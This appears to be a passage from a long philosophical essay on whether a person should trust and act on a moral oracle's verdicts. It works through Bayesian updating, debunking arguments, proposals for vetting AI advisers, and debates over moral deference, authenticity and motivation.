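Howell's second reply is that people don't have to do the testing themselves. Most of us trust scientists because of their positions and the journals they publish in, and we trust the journals because other people say they are good. At the highest levels of science, only a few specialists can judge one another's records, but it is still sensible for outsiders to defer to them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks each listener must test the oracle personally. But someone must have tested it, and those specialists would have had to use their own moral judgement.

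Howell also doubts that listeners always need proof of reliability. If they had to establish that a source was reliable before learning from it, they would need a second source to do that, a third to establish that the second was reliable, and so on forever. So some sources must be able to give people knowledge before anyone has shown that they are reliable. People believe a stranger's directions to the station, for example, unless the stranger looks obviously unreliable. One could object that moral disagreement gives listeners a standing reason to suspect moral testimony, a reason they don't have with directions. Howell answers that many moral questions are hardly controversial, and that if disagreement were enough to discredit moral testimony, it would also discredit everyone's own moral intuitions.

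I don't think the comparison with strangers gives us much reason to trust an oracle, because people have asked for directions all their lives and know roughly how often strangers get them wrong.

 No one has that kind of experience with a first oracle.

### What a surprising answer should do

Suppose testing has gone well, and the oracle says "no" to only 1% of true claims and "yes" to only 1% of false ones. The lawyer thinks there is a 20% chance that teaching would be better for her, and the oracle says it would be.

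Imagine 1,000 claims in which she has the same 20% confidence. If her confidence is well judged, about 200 are true, and the oracle says yes to 198 of those. The other 800 are false, and it says yes to 8 of them. So 198 of the 206 yeses are correct, and she should now be about 96% confident that teaching is better.

Now suppose she asks whether it would be better for her to spend the rest of her life alone in a cellar, and she thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it would. Out of 100,000 claims this unlikely, 100 are true and 99,900 are false. An oracle that errs on 1% of questions says yes to 99 of the true ones and 999 of the false ones. Only 99 of those 1,098 yeses are correct, so a yes should raise her confidence to about 9%.

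Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If *p* is her confidence beforehand, her confidence after a yes should be

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

Equivalently, a yes multiplies the odds by 99. If a second oracle were equally accurate and made its errors independently of the first, a yes from both would multiply the odds by 99 twice and raise her confidence in the cellar to about 91%. Asking the same oracle again wouldn't have this effect, because it would probably repeat any mistake.

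If the oracle never errs, the 0.01 in the formula becomes zero and the result is 1 for any *p* above zero, however implausible the claim was. This is why thought experiments with a perfect oracle seem to force the listener to accept its answer. The storyteller can stipulate that the oracle is perfect, but a listener inside the story has to rely on evidence, and no finite run of correct answers shows that the error rate is exactly zero. She might also have misunderstood the question, or someone might have tampered with the machine since the last test.

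Even a small doubt of this kind matters a great deal. Suppose the lawyer is 95% confident that the oracle works as advertised, with its 1% error rate, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is only tossing a coin. A yes then affects both her opinion of the claim and her opinion of the oracle:

| Confidence in the claim beforehand | After a yes, if the error rate is certainly 1% | After a yes, with a 5% chance that the oracle is guessing | Confidence that the oracle works, after that yes |
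|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 20% | 96% | 87% | 89% |
| 1% | 50% | 22% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2.7% | 29% |

"Teach" costs the oracle little of her trust. After the answer about the cellar, she should think it is probably broken.

### The stone tablet

Yudkowsky's *The Moral Void* (2008) begins with a mock interview question that asks people who want to build safe AI whether they would kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do. Candidates who answer "no" must say when else they would refuse to do the right thing, while those who answer "yes" must say how right it would have to be, and for how many babies.

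Yudkowsky then imagines that morality is written on a stone tablet in the structure of the universe, and that someone reads it and finds the words "Pain Is Good". He asks what the reader would have *wished* the tablet to say, and suggests that perhaps she should do that instead. He also asks, if an external morality required people to kill, "why should you even listen?"

One reason not to listen, from the calculation above, is that a tablet with such a message is probably a fake. But Yudkowsky's question is about a genuine one. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he asks whether there could be a morality that human beings don't perceive, don't want to perceive, and would never find any argument for adopting. If there could, he asks what would make it morality, rather than a stone tablet that happens to say "Thou shalt murder". On this view, an oracle could report the tablet accurately and still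 not tell people what is better in the sense they meant when they asked.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers disagreed. One wrote that if the tablet said pain was good, he would call his own intuition wrong and try to follow the tablet, because that is what "morality" means. He argued that he couldn't write a tablet to suit his intuitions, since a psychopath could do the same. Another thought Yudkowsky's question was dangerous because people can ask it about any moral argument they dislike.

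The second reader has a point. Consider a slave trader in 1750 who gives a 0.1% chance to the claim that his trade is wrong. He consults a good oracle, hears that it is wrong, raises his confidence to 2.7% and concludes that the oracle is broken. He uses the same arithmetic that a decent person would use to reject a faulty oracle's answer, but his initial 0.1% is far too low and he can't see that.

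Yudkowsky is more worried about people who give up their judgement too easily. He describes a 1966 study in which the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin told 1,066 schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua, whose army killed every man, woman and child in Jericho. Tamarin asked whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly, and 66% of the children approved while 26% totally disapproved. When he told another 168 children the same story about a "General Lin" in a Chinese kingdom 3,000 years ago, only 7% approved and 75% totally disapproved. Yudkowsky concludes that the word "God" can switch off a person's morality, and he suspects that the word "morality" could too. An oracle with a reputation for moral reliability might have the same effect.

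The study doesn't quite isolate the effect of God's authority, because Joshua was also a hero of the children's own tradition and General Lin was a stranger. That is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on conviction, because the children who approved of Joshua had learned whom to admire, and the massacre seemed right to them. They presumably did not feel that they had stopped using their own judgement.

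### Convictions with suspect origins

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the general worry with an example. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. Evolutionary debunking arguments, which include Street's Darwinian dilemma, treat natural selection like this pill. Upbringing and culture can raise the same suspicion, as they do with Tamarin's children.

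Philosophers have used local debunking arguments against the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, against egoism, and against ranking human beings above other animals. Global debunking arguments apply to all of morality. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, discusses global arguments by Street and Richard Joyce, which are meant to show that if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified. Koon thinks such arguments are fairly secure, provided one accepts calibrationism, roughly the view that people should match their confidence to how reliable they have reason to think their judgement is. Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible kind, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a huge part of what one believes.

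Debunking can change the probability the lawyer starts with. Suppose the oracle tells her that it is no better for a murderer to suffer than for anyone else to. She is shocked, and at first she puts the prior probability of this claim at 0.1%. Then she reflects that a taste for revenge would have helped her ancestors deter their enemies whether or not anyone deserved to suffer, and she decides she was entitled to only about 98% confidence that the claim is false. If she starts at 2% instead, a yes from an oracle with a 1% error rate raises her confidence in the claim to about 67%. She only had to be less sure of her old view before asking, not convinced that it was wrong. Dale and Saad similarly note that debunking can force people to take seriously moral views that they had dismissed as too implausible to consider.

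It is hard to say how far she should go. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects experimental and theoretical reasons to think moral judgements are imperfect. It also lists several replies, from challenging the experiments to accepting the unreliability and trying to overcome it, and finds it unclear whether any succeed. Dale and Saad warn against going too far. An AI that had learned to discard prejudice against animals because it comes from tribal instincts might also discard the importance we give to friends and family, which has similar origins but may well be justified.

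If a global argument showed that all the lawyer's moral judgements were worthless, she would have no grounds for rejecting the tablet. But she would also have no grounds for trusting the oracle, because she tested it by comparing its answers with those judgements. She would need evidence from outside morality that the oracle is reliable. A local argument discredits only some of her judgements, so she can still test the oracle against the rest.

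### Selecting machines on questions with checkable answers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, has proposed a way to obtain such credentials. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes the plan. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. For example, the systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, simplicity, judgements about particular cases and general principles. The developers would then test them in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and put uncheckable philosophical questions to those that did best.

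This is Howell's first reply on a much larger scale, but Howell's listener tests the app on easy moral questions before trusting it on hard ones, whereas Shulman's testers need no moral judgement. The credentials problem therefore doesn't arise during the test, and debunking the testers' values wouldn't affect the result. However, the testers have to generalize much further, from the questions in the test to the questions they care about.

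Bentham's Bulldog gives some reasons to think the step is possible. People seem to know plenty of things they can't directly verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they pass out of the visible universe, or that the universe is not five minutes old. Evolution never selected people for solving philosophical puzzles, but their general ability to reason apparently let them make progress anyway, and a machine with a better general ability might do better. If subjectivists are right, AIs have an easier job, because what people would want is closer to something one can test. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that AIs could ever find the correct answers to the moral questions that matter.

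The obvious objection, which he raises himself, is that good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning about the others. Success in science may mostly be a matter of finding simple theories that fit the data. In ethics, a thinker may need the right intuitions to start with, and a system that starts from the wrong ones could reason its way to a perfectly consistent and mistaken view. He also mentions the possibility that a machine unable to feel pain couldn't see what is bad about it. (He replies that systems trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions, and that if consciousness really is necessary, people should build conscious ones.)

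Excellent results in physics may show that a system errs on fewer than 1% of physics questions, yet provide very little evidence about how often it errs on questions like whether teaching is better than law. Agreement between systems that reason differently would help, because they are less likely to all make the same mistake. But systems trained on the same human writing may share human errors, and then consulting them all would be more like asking one oracle several times than asking several independent ones.

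In another proposal from the post, philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever its conclusions, and use the grades to produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than themselves. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they can, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good than to write it. One of Forethought's readers said this was not at all obvious. Even if it is true, the process may lead to different conclusions, because an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled and never agree.

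Another reader thought Shulman's testers should use careful argument to adjust for the ways ethics differs from checkable questions, rather than simply extrapolate from those questions. Someone in the discussion proposed adding test cases from philosophy where people are confident of the answer. The reader thought this an improvement but wanted more. The testers could also ask whether the principles a system reasons by are plausible in themselves, and they would need a method for deciding which answers to mark as right. They would then be relying on their own philosophical judgement again, which brings back the credentials problem in a milder form, since they would also have the results from mathematics and forecasting.

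In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that even if AI systems can make great advances, society may need a lot of work on its ability to "trust, verify, and test claims of honest AI advice". A system might therefore be reliable for years before its listeners had good reason to believe it. One commenter on the Forethought post predicted that a superintelligence will deny moral realism and that philosophers like the post's author will refuse to accept its answer. Whether their refusal would be reasonable depends on how confident they should have been in realism beforehand, which they can't determine from the system's record in mathematics.

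## Should a person take the oracle's word?

Suppose the lawyer has tested the oracle and has good reason to trust it. She may still wonder whether to believe something about right and wrong just because the oracle says so. Howell isolates this question by assuming that moral truths exist and that an app, Google Morals, reports them. Someone deciding whether to eat a steak could look up whether the pleasure justifies the animal's suffering, but Howell would still find something wrong with relying on the answer.

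In his sense, a person defers only while she believes something because someone else does, and she stops deferring once she sees the point of the advice and would believe it anyway. She can even defer to her former self. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to think his wife's name was Lanie should believe it. But if he learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would be strange for him to adopt that opinion for the same reason. The credentials problem doesn't explain why this is strange, since he has no reason to think his former self was a liar or a worse judge than he is now.

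Howell separates several kinds of deference, and the lawyer could ask the oracle a question of each kind.

- **Empirical deference.** She already thinks it wrong to cause pain for trivial reasons, but she doesn't know whether fish feel any. She asks whether it would be better to order the trout or the lentils. The answer looks moral, but all she lacked was a fact about fish.
- **Derivative deference.** An old friend at her firm has made a mistake that cost a client money, and the client hasn't noticed. She values both loyalty and honesty, and asks whether it would be better to tell the client or keep quiet. The oracle weighs values that she already has.
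- **Foundational deference.** She asks whether it would be better to spare a fish an hour of pain or a child a minute of it. Nothing she values settles how much fish count. If she accepts the answer, she accepts a value that she did not have before and could not have worked out from the others.

Howell finds empirical deference harmless, derivative deference somewhat troubling and foundational deference the worst. A one-word verdict doesn't show the person asking which kind of deference accepting it would involve. The answer "teach" might depend on facts about school hours, on a weighing of things she cares about, or on a good she has never recognised. She can find out a little by varying the question. If the oracle prefers lentils to trout, but would prefer the trout if trout felt nothing, then pain explains the first answer.

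### The risk of wronging someone

Enoch, the critic of idealized desires, defends deferring to moral experts in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimize their risk of acting wrongly. Following a better judge lowers that risk, so it can be admirable and sometimes obligatory.

Enoch's main example is his own record in wartime, which Knutzen retells in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*. When fighting breaks out, Enoch shares the nationalist fervour of other Israelis, and some weeks later he regrets it. His colleague Alon usually takes the sober view from the start. Enoch has noticed this pattern, so he thinks that if he must vote early in the next war, he should adopt Alon's opinion of it. If he insisted on making up his own mind, other people would suffer for his mistake.

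Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) makes the more general claim that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. Fileva's *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2022) explains the reasoning. If a man needs to be told that burning cats for fun is wrong, the trouble is his ignorance, and a man who needs to be told that two and two make four has a comparable problem. When the question is hard, ignorance is no disgrace, and it makes sense to ask.

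Fileva isn't convinced, because convenience is a good enough reason to let a friend work out the tip but a poor reason to let a friend decide whether a war is just. That seems right about friends. They make mistakes, so leaving the question to them out of laziness shows too little concern for the people who might suffer. But Google Morals makes no mistakes, so asking it is both the easiest and the most careful thing a person can do, and it is harder to see what someone who asks it has neglected.

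### What an answer is worth

The benefit of asking can be calculated in a simple case. The lawyer is the executor of a will and has to give a sum of money to one of two charities. Charity A makes fish farms less painful for the fish, and charity B buys glasses for schoolchildren. She thinks two moral views are equally likely. On one, fish pain matters a great deal, and on the other it doesn't matter at all. The glasses are equally valuable on both views.

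| | If fish matter | If fish don't matter | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Give to B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask a perfect oracle, then give | 10 | 4 | 7 |

Without the oracle, she should give to A, which has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If she can ask first, there is a 50% chance that she hears fish matter, gives to A and achieves 10. Otherwise she gives to B and achieves 4. The average is 7, so asking raises the expected value by 2. The whole gain comes from the case in which fish don't matter, because if they do, she would have given to A anyway.

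The oracle can be useful without being perfect. Suppose it is right with probability *r*, whichever view is true. When it says that fish don't matter, A is worth 10(1 − *r*) on average, which is less than 4 only if *r* is above 0.6. An oracle that is right between 40% and 60% of the time is no use to her, because she would do best to give to A whatever it said. (One that was right less than 40% of the time would be useful, because she could do the opposite of what it said.) Above 60%, asking gives her 5*r* + 2 on average, which is 6.95 if the oracle is right 99% of the time.

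These sums assume that the two moral views share a scale, so that one point is worth the same on both. Neither view guarantees this. If a point on the second view were worth ten on the first, the glasses would count for 40 under the second view. B's expected value would rise to 22, and without an oracle she should give to B instead. Moral hedging faces the same difficulty. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) describes hedging as weighing the reasons each moral theory offers by how likely the theory is and how strong the reasons are. This requires comparing the strength of reasons across theories.

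If the oracle is perfect, the lawyer can choose without knowing the exchange rate between the two views. She gives to A if the oracle says fish matter and to B if it says they don't. She needs the exchange rate only to work out how much the answer is worth, for example if the oracle charges a fee.

Harman (2015) rejects the idea behind all these calculations, that a person's moral uncertainty affects what she should do. If something is morally required, she should do it, however unsure she is. Otherwise, Harman argues, people convinced of a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it, and they aren't. This is a serious objection to Enoch's argument, but it gives a person little excuse for not consulting the oracle. On Harman's view, if giving to A is required, the lawyer's doubts neither change that nor excuse her for giving to B, so she has good reason to find out whether it is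 required.

She can act on the calculation without believing the oracle, since the money does as much good if she sends it unconvinced. Howell calls this active deference, and gives the example of a man with a shaky sense of style who wears whichever shirt his wife recommends without forming an opinion about whether it looks best. Howell suspects that active deference is more objectionable in morality than in dress, but his argument, like most of the case against moral deference, is about belief.

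### Objections, tested on an app that is always right

Alison Hills, the best-known critic of moral deference, considers in *Moral Testimony* (2013) someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. Everyone agrees that this person may take a friend's word about whether animals can suffer. It seems worse for her to take the friend's word that eating meat is permissible and act on it without thinking the question through. One explanation is that she ought to acquire and use moral understanding.

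Howell reports that Hills takes understanding why something is wrong to be a set of abilities. A person who understands can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. Someone who asks Google Morals whether it is wrong to hurt animals that can't reason, and reads "yes", may have none of these abilities. She might not know, for example, what to think about animals that have no conception of themselves.

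This matters less if the app is always right and always in her pocket, because she can ask again. But the only reason she can give the farmer whose living is at stake is that the app said so. She also has to know when to ask, and a lawyer without a sophisticated moral sensibility would never have thought to ask about fish. As Howell notes, somebody who wanted to defer about every moral matter would already need that sensibility to recognise one.

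So she needs some understanding even if the app is perfect, but that doesn't mean she should refuse its answers until she has it. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, argues that the value of understanding shows that moral knowledge from testimony lacks something, but not that people should avoid relying on testimony, which may be one stage of a longer inquiry. Hills herself allows that there are probably situations in which a person has most reason to defer.

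Howell doubts that understanding is what is missing. He imagines Sam, who has written two excellent dissertations, one defending utilitarianism and the other attacking it. Sam has to decide whether to kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five other people. He asks the app which theory is true, and it says utilitarianism. If the app is right, Sam knows what to do and can explain why better than almost anyone, but something still seems wrong with him. Ursula has no theory and explains herself badly, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Most people would admire her more than Sam.

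Howell thinks the difference lies in character. A belief someone holds by deference is usually isolated from her feelings, motives and other beliefs. His example is Gary, who wants to do right, distrusts his own intuitions and obeys the app every time. Gary's good deeds show that he wants to do right, but not that he is kind or generous. If the app tells him to give money away, he may feel a selfish pang that a generous person would not.

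Gary's defect would be the same even if the app never erred, so Howell's objection survives the test better than Hills's. But it is a weak reason not to ask, and Howell doesn't offer it as one. He says that when someone can't learn a moral fact in any other way without great hardship, she may be right to defer almost always, since otherwise she is likely to do something impermissible. Taking away Gary's phone would not make him generous, and in the short run he would do more harm. The best argument for taking it away is that he might develop better feelings if he had to decide for himself. A perfect app may even be worse for him in this respect than a mediocre one, because it never gives him an answer that shocks him into thinking.

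Andreas Mogensen has suggested another explanation, that moral judgements based on testimony are not authentic because they don't express the person who makes them. Fileva replies that authenticity matters only once a person has met the demands of morality, so it can't explain why people shouldn't always defer if that gave them the best chance of meeting those demands. Her reply is strongest when the app is always right. Suppose it tells the lawyer to inform the client of her friend's mistake, but she keeps quiet because loyalty is part of who she is. The authenticity of her silence would not console the client, who has lost money.

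Fileva's own explanation is that modern Western societies treat morality as a joint enterprise to which everyone has a duty to contribute their judgement, much as citizens have a duty to take part in politics. Many religious and traditional communities don't expect this, and are more comfortable with deference. If everyone's judgement is needed because no single authority is wise enough, an infallible app would remove that need. But Fileva also thinks deference can deprive people of their dignity. She quotes Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's judgement all his life and finds that he can't even say he made his own mistakes. His story is sad in large part because his employer was badly misguided. A butler whose employer was right about everything would be harder to pity, though he too would have decided little in his own life.

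### A presumption against deferring

Knutzen thinks both sides go too far, and proposes a general presumption against moral deference that other reasons can override. He argues from two observations. The first is the familiar one that it is odd to believe that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong only because a friend says so, but not odd to trust the friend about where the foxes live. The second is that keeping a moral belief on someone's word is generally worse than acquiring it that way. If the friend's word is still a person's only reason twenty years later, she has neglected to think the matter through, a criticism nobody would make if the belief were about the foxes' mating habits.

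He does not base the presumption on understanding. Understanding is hard to achieve, and if it were the reason not to defer, the reason would be weak wherever the chance of achieving it was low. People might then have more reason to defer about torture than about meat, and those with little education would have more reason to defer than philosophers. Knutzen wants a reason that applies more evenly. He finds it in what people need in order to take part in moral life:

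- They need to be able to justify themselves to one another with reasons that are actually theirs.
- They need to correct bad norms, which goes better when many people think independently and errors can't spread by imitation.
- They should grasp the point of rules that bind everyone and that carry heavy penalties.
- They need skill in moral reasoning, and someone who fills in her moral map by deference learns less about how its parts connect.

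If the oracle never errs, it has no errors to spread, so the second of these no longer counts against deferring. The others don't depend on the adviser's mistakes, but they support only thinking about the question at some point. None requires the lawyer to act against the answer, or without it, today. Knutzen agrees that the lawyer should defer when she has to act, the stakes are substantial, and she reasonably believes someone else is better placed to judge. Deciding whether to turn off a coma patient's life support is a clear example.

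When less is at stake, he thinks people may take some moral risk to exercise their own judgement. He compares them to parents, who may raise their own children even if someone else would do it better. This comparison is less convincing when the better judge is an oracle. If a parent gives up a child, both lose the relationship. The lawyer gives up very little by asking the oracle, since she can act on its answer and still go on thinking about the question. If her error would harm an innocent client, wanting practice is a weak reason to rely on her own judgement.

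She could get the practice anyway by working out her own answer before she asks. If the two answers differ and someone else would bear the risk, she can act on the oracle's and then try to see what she missed. But people think less hard when they know the right answer is coming, as anyone who has used a textbook with solutions at the back will recognise.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

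Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski have argued that when a person defers to an authority, the authority's judgement should replace the reasons she already had. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the argument and considers whether it applies to machines.

The argument is based on the adviser's track record. Suppose the lawyer answers about 70% of hard yes-or-no questions correctly, and the oracle about 99%. If she always adopts its answers, she will be right about 99% of the time. When she overrules it, she relies on the less reliable judgment. If their errors are independent, she is right and the oracle is wrong in 0.7% of cases (0.70 × 0.01), while the oracle is right and she is wrong in 29.7% (0.30 × 0.99). So the oracle is right in about 98% of their disagreements.

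But that figure is an average over all their disagreements, and she doesn't have to treat them all alike. For example, she had thought there was a 0.1% chance that spending the rest of her life in a cellar was a good idea. When she weighed the oracle's yes against that opinion, she became only 9% confident that she should move in. If she had replaced her opinion with the oracle's, she would have been 99% confident. By weighing its answers against her own opinions, she can follow the oracle about teaching and still stay out of the cellar. If the oracle never erred, the two policies would give the same result, since both would make her certain of whatever it said.

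Weighing the oracle's answer against one's own opinion is the better policy if a person's initial confidence is well judged, but it may not be. The slave trader of 1750 weighed a good oracle's answer against his own conviction and went on trading, when he would have done better to replace his opinion with the oracle's. Raz and Zagzebski's advice therefore makes most sense for people who have reason to distrust their initial opinion on the subject, as Enoch does when a war begins.

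Lange thinks the usual objections to replacement are more serious when the adviser is a machine. Users who know its record may assume that it has considered everything they know. It doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt, so they get fewer signs that something has gone wrong. And if it gives no reasons, as when a user hears only "teach", a user who discards her own reasons has nothing left to reason with.

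He prefers to treat the machine's output as one weighty reason among others. His rule is that a user should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four circumstances:

1. The question lies outside the area in which the system has been shown to work.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated error.
3. A comparably reliable adviser disagrees.
4. The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

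Otherwise she should defer. This instruction brings the rule closer to replacement than Lange's description suggests. If the oracle recommends the cellar and none of the four circumstances applies, she has to go there under the rule. She could avoid this only by counting the answer's absurdity as evidence of error, but then her own opinion would determine whether she defers.

The fourth circumstance is often easy to deal with. Suppose the lawyer once promised her father that she would keep the practice going, and she suspects the oracle doesn't know. She can mention the promise and ask again. If the oracle still says "teach", it has already taken the promise into account, and she would be counting the promise twice if she held it against the answer.

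The principle of "epistemic heed" is a compromise meant for a world with a perfect superintelligence. People should use their own reason as much as possible, then compare their judgement with the superintelligence's and take its superiority seriously where the two differ. This may seem a waste of effort if the superintelligence is always right. Defenders of the principle answer that people jog for the exercise even though a car would be quicker. Exercise is a good reason to go on foot when nobody else needs them to arrive quickly, but not when they are taking a heart-attack patient to hospital. Heeding also involves understanding the superintelligence's reasoning, which an oracle that gives only verdicts doesn't provide.

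### Taking advice about one's own life

Enoch's argument is much weaker when applied to the lawyer's original question, which was about her own good. If she ignores the oracle, stays in law and has a duller life, she may have been foolish, but she has probably wronged nobody. An executor who gambles with other people's money can be accused of something more serious than foolishness.

Some of the objections to deferring are weaker here too. On the ideal adviser account, "teach" is what she would want for herself if she knew enough. If she accepts the answer, her deference is derivative, since the values are hers and she only lacks a good view of where they lead. If realists are right, the answer may instead depend on a good that means nothing to her, and her deference would then be foundational. But authenticity matters more than it did in the client's case, because no one else's claims override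 it and people may reasonably accept a somewhat worse life in order to have one that is their own. Knutzen conjectures that his presumption extends to questions such as whom to marry or whether to have chemotherapy, because it matters that people make up their own minds about them.

*Uncomfortable Decisions*, by the psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher L. A. Paul, begins with a joke about a behavioural economist who is agonizing over a job offer. A friend reminds her that she teaches decision-making and tells her to list the pros and cons, weight them and add them up. "For God's sake," she yells, "this is serious!" Bloom and Paul think the joke works because people dislike impersonal ways of making important decisions. They suggest that people may want autonomy, authenticity or both. Autonomy means making the decision oneself, on any grounds at all. Authenticity here means choosing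 a life after imagining what it would be like to live it.

Their economist could hire a benevolent AI to find the job that people like her have enjoyed most. For a small extra fee, it would turn down the other job for her. She would probably be happier, but her decision would be neither autonomous nor authentic. If she instead asked only for the figures and then chose, her decision would be autonomous but still not authentic. In machine ethics, the first service is a genie and the second is an oracle. An oracle preserves its listener's autonomy as long as she doesn't obey it automatically.

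Bloom thinks that people who trust the information and keep the final say have all they need. However vividly someone imagines her options, he argues, she must in the end rank one above the others. Paul objects that numbers can't capture what it is like to lead a life, and that big choices change the person who makes them. A dentist might rate her happiness at +4, while the pianist she could have become would rate hers at +2 but call her life far more satisfying. Each would be glad not to be the other. An AI that recommends dentistry because it scores higher may be replacing what the person now cares about instead of serving it.

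Part of this complaint doesn't apply to the oracle, which is by assumption right about which life is better and need not judge that by happiness alone. But the life it recommends may still change what she cares about, and its answer can't give her the imaginative grasp of the two lives that Paul wants her to have.

That is a reason to do without the oracle only if she could gain that grasp without it. Paul has argued elsewhere that people often can't. Someone without children, for instance, can't fully imagine being a parent. A person who refuses to ask in such a case is guessing, which isn't an authentic choice in Paul's sense, and by asking she would lose only the chance to guess. The objection is stronger when she can imagine the options, as when the lawyer is comparing two similar firms, but then she also has less need of an oracle. Teaching probably lies in between. She can't imagine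 ten years of it, but after a fortnight in a school she could imagine a good deal more than she can now, and the oracle could tell her whether the fortnight would be worth it.

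## How can an answer become something the person values?

Suppose the lawyer believes the oracle and is now firmly convinced that teaching would be better for her, but on Monday morning she still wants to go to the office. Her case differs from ordinary weakness of will because she has no desire to teach, whereas a typical weak-willed smoker does want to stop.

### Wanting whatever is better

She presumably wants her life to go well. If she wants whatever is better for her and learns that teaching is better, she can come to want to teach, much as someone who wants the fastest train comes to want the 8.15 when she learns that it is the fastest. Philosophers call her desire for whatever is better *de dicto*, because she wants whatever fits a description. A desire for a particular thing is *de re*. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains the difference with W. V. Quine's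 sentence "I want a sloop", which can mean de dicto that the speaker would be happy to own any sloop, or de re that she wants a particular one, perhaps the blue one in the harbour.

The lawyer's de dicto desire may be enough to make her resign from her firm, but it doesn't amount to caring about teaching. If she discovered the next day that the oracle had misheard her question, and that the better career was bookbinding, her wish to teach would disappear at once and she wouldn't miss it. Someone who cared about teaching de re would feel she was giving something up.

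Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people care directly about the things they judge to be right, rather than only wanting to do whatever is right. When a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motives reliably change too. For example, a lifelong libertarian voter loses an argument with a friend, decides that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and now wants to. Externalists think that a moral judgement can leave a person unmoved, so they need some other desire to explain her new motive. Her old desire to vote libertarian can't explain it. A standing desire to do whatever is right could, but Smith thinks that this would make her a moral fetishist, like a man who saves his wife instead of a stranger only because he wants to do what is right and believes that saving her is right, when a good husband would simply want to save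 her.

Smith concluded that moral judgements motivate people by themselves, unless those people are practically irrational, for example because their will is weak. If the same holds for judgements about one's own good, the lawyer is indifferent either because she is irrational or because she doesn't really believe the oracle.

Lillehammer replies that the husband in Smith's example hasn't changed his mind about anything, so the example can't show what ought to move someone who has. He also describes people whose de dicto desire does them credit:

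- A woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She doesn't care about her husband's feelings that evening, but she wants to do what is right, and so she goes home.
- A father discovers that his son is a murderer who will be executed if anyone reports him. The father reports him because it is right. It would be strange to think him a better man if he had directly wanted to send his son to his death.
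- A man who has always thought morality undemanding becomes convinced that it requires him to sacrifice everything he has. It might be admirable if he eventually cared directly about what he now thinks is right, but nobody should blame him if he doesn't at first.

The lawyer is most like the last of these. Her de dicto desire leads her to leave her old life for a new one before she has any feeling for the new one. Lillehammer adds that externalists can explain how direct concern develops later, through experience, education and reflection. A mercenary who has seen the horrors of war may come to care about other people's suffering for its own sake. Bosco (2025) also doubts that the charge of fetishism is as decisive against externalism as Smith thought.

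Smith's principle also awkwardly implies that failing to want what one judges right is always irrational, however poor the judgement. If the lawyer had believed a fraud who told her to become a bookbinder, her reluctance to bind books would have been irrational. Lillehammer suggests a weaker principle, that a person who judges that she should do something but remains unmoved is irrational only if she really has a reason to do it. So it matters whether the lawyer, who cares so little about teaching, has a reason to teach.

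### Reasons she could reach from where she is

Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and External Reasons*, argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by sound deliberation from what already motivates her. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. Sound deliberation would correct his false belief, and he would then look for gin elsewhere.

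Williams understands both motivation and deliberation broadly. Motivation includes loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation. Deliberation includes finding means to an end, fitting several aims into one life, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would count as an entertaining evening. It also includes imagination, because someone who pictures an outcome more concretely may lose her desire for it or acquire a new one. So the lawyer may have a reason to teach that she hasn't noticed. Perhaps the part of her work she likes best is explaining a difficult judgement to a frightened client, and it hasn't occurred to her that teachers spend their days explaining things.

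But Williams thinks that deliberation has to start from motives a person already has. His example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. He hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. His family can say that there is a reason for him to join anyway, which Williams calls an external reason. Williams argues that believing them would give Owen a new motive, which they think he would get by considering the matter correctly. But by assumption he has no motive to reason from. Williams concludes that Owen's family are bluffing if they call him irrational. They can still call someone like him selfish or inconsiderate, or say that things would be better if he enlisted.

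For Williams, then, the oracle can truthfully say "teaching is better" even if the lawyer has no reason to teach. It can add "and you have a reason to" only if she could reach a decision to teach by reasoning from what she cares about. In practice, she nearly always could. If she wants whatever is better for her, the verdict connects teaching with that desire, and she has a reason of Williams's kind, though it may be weak and other reasons may outweigh it.

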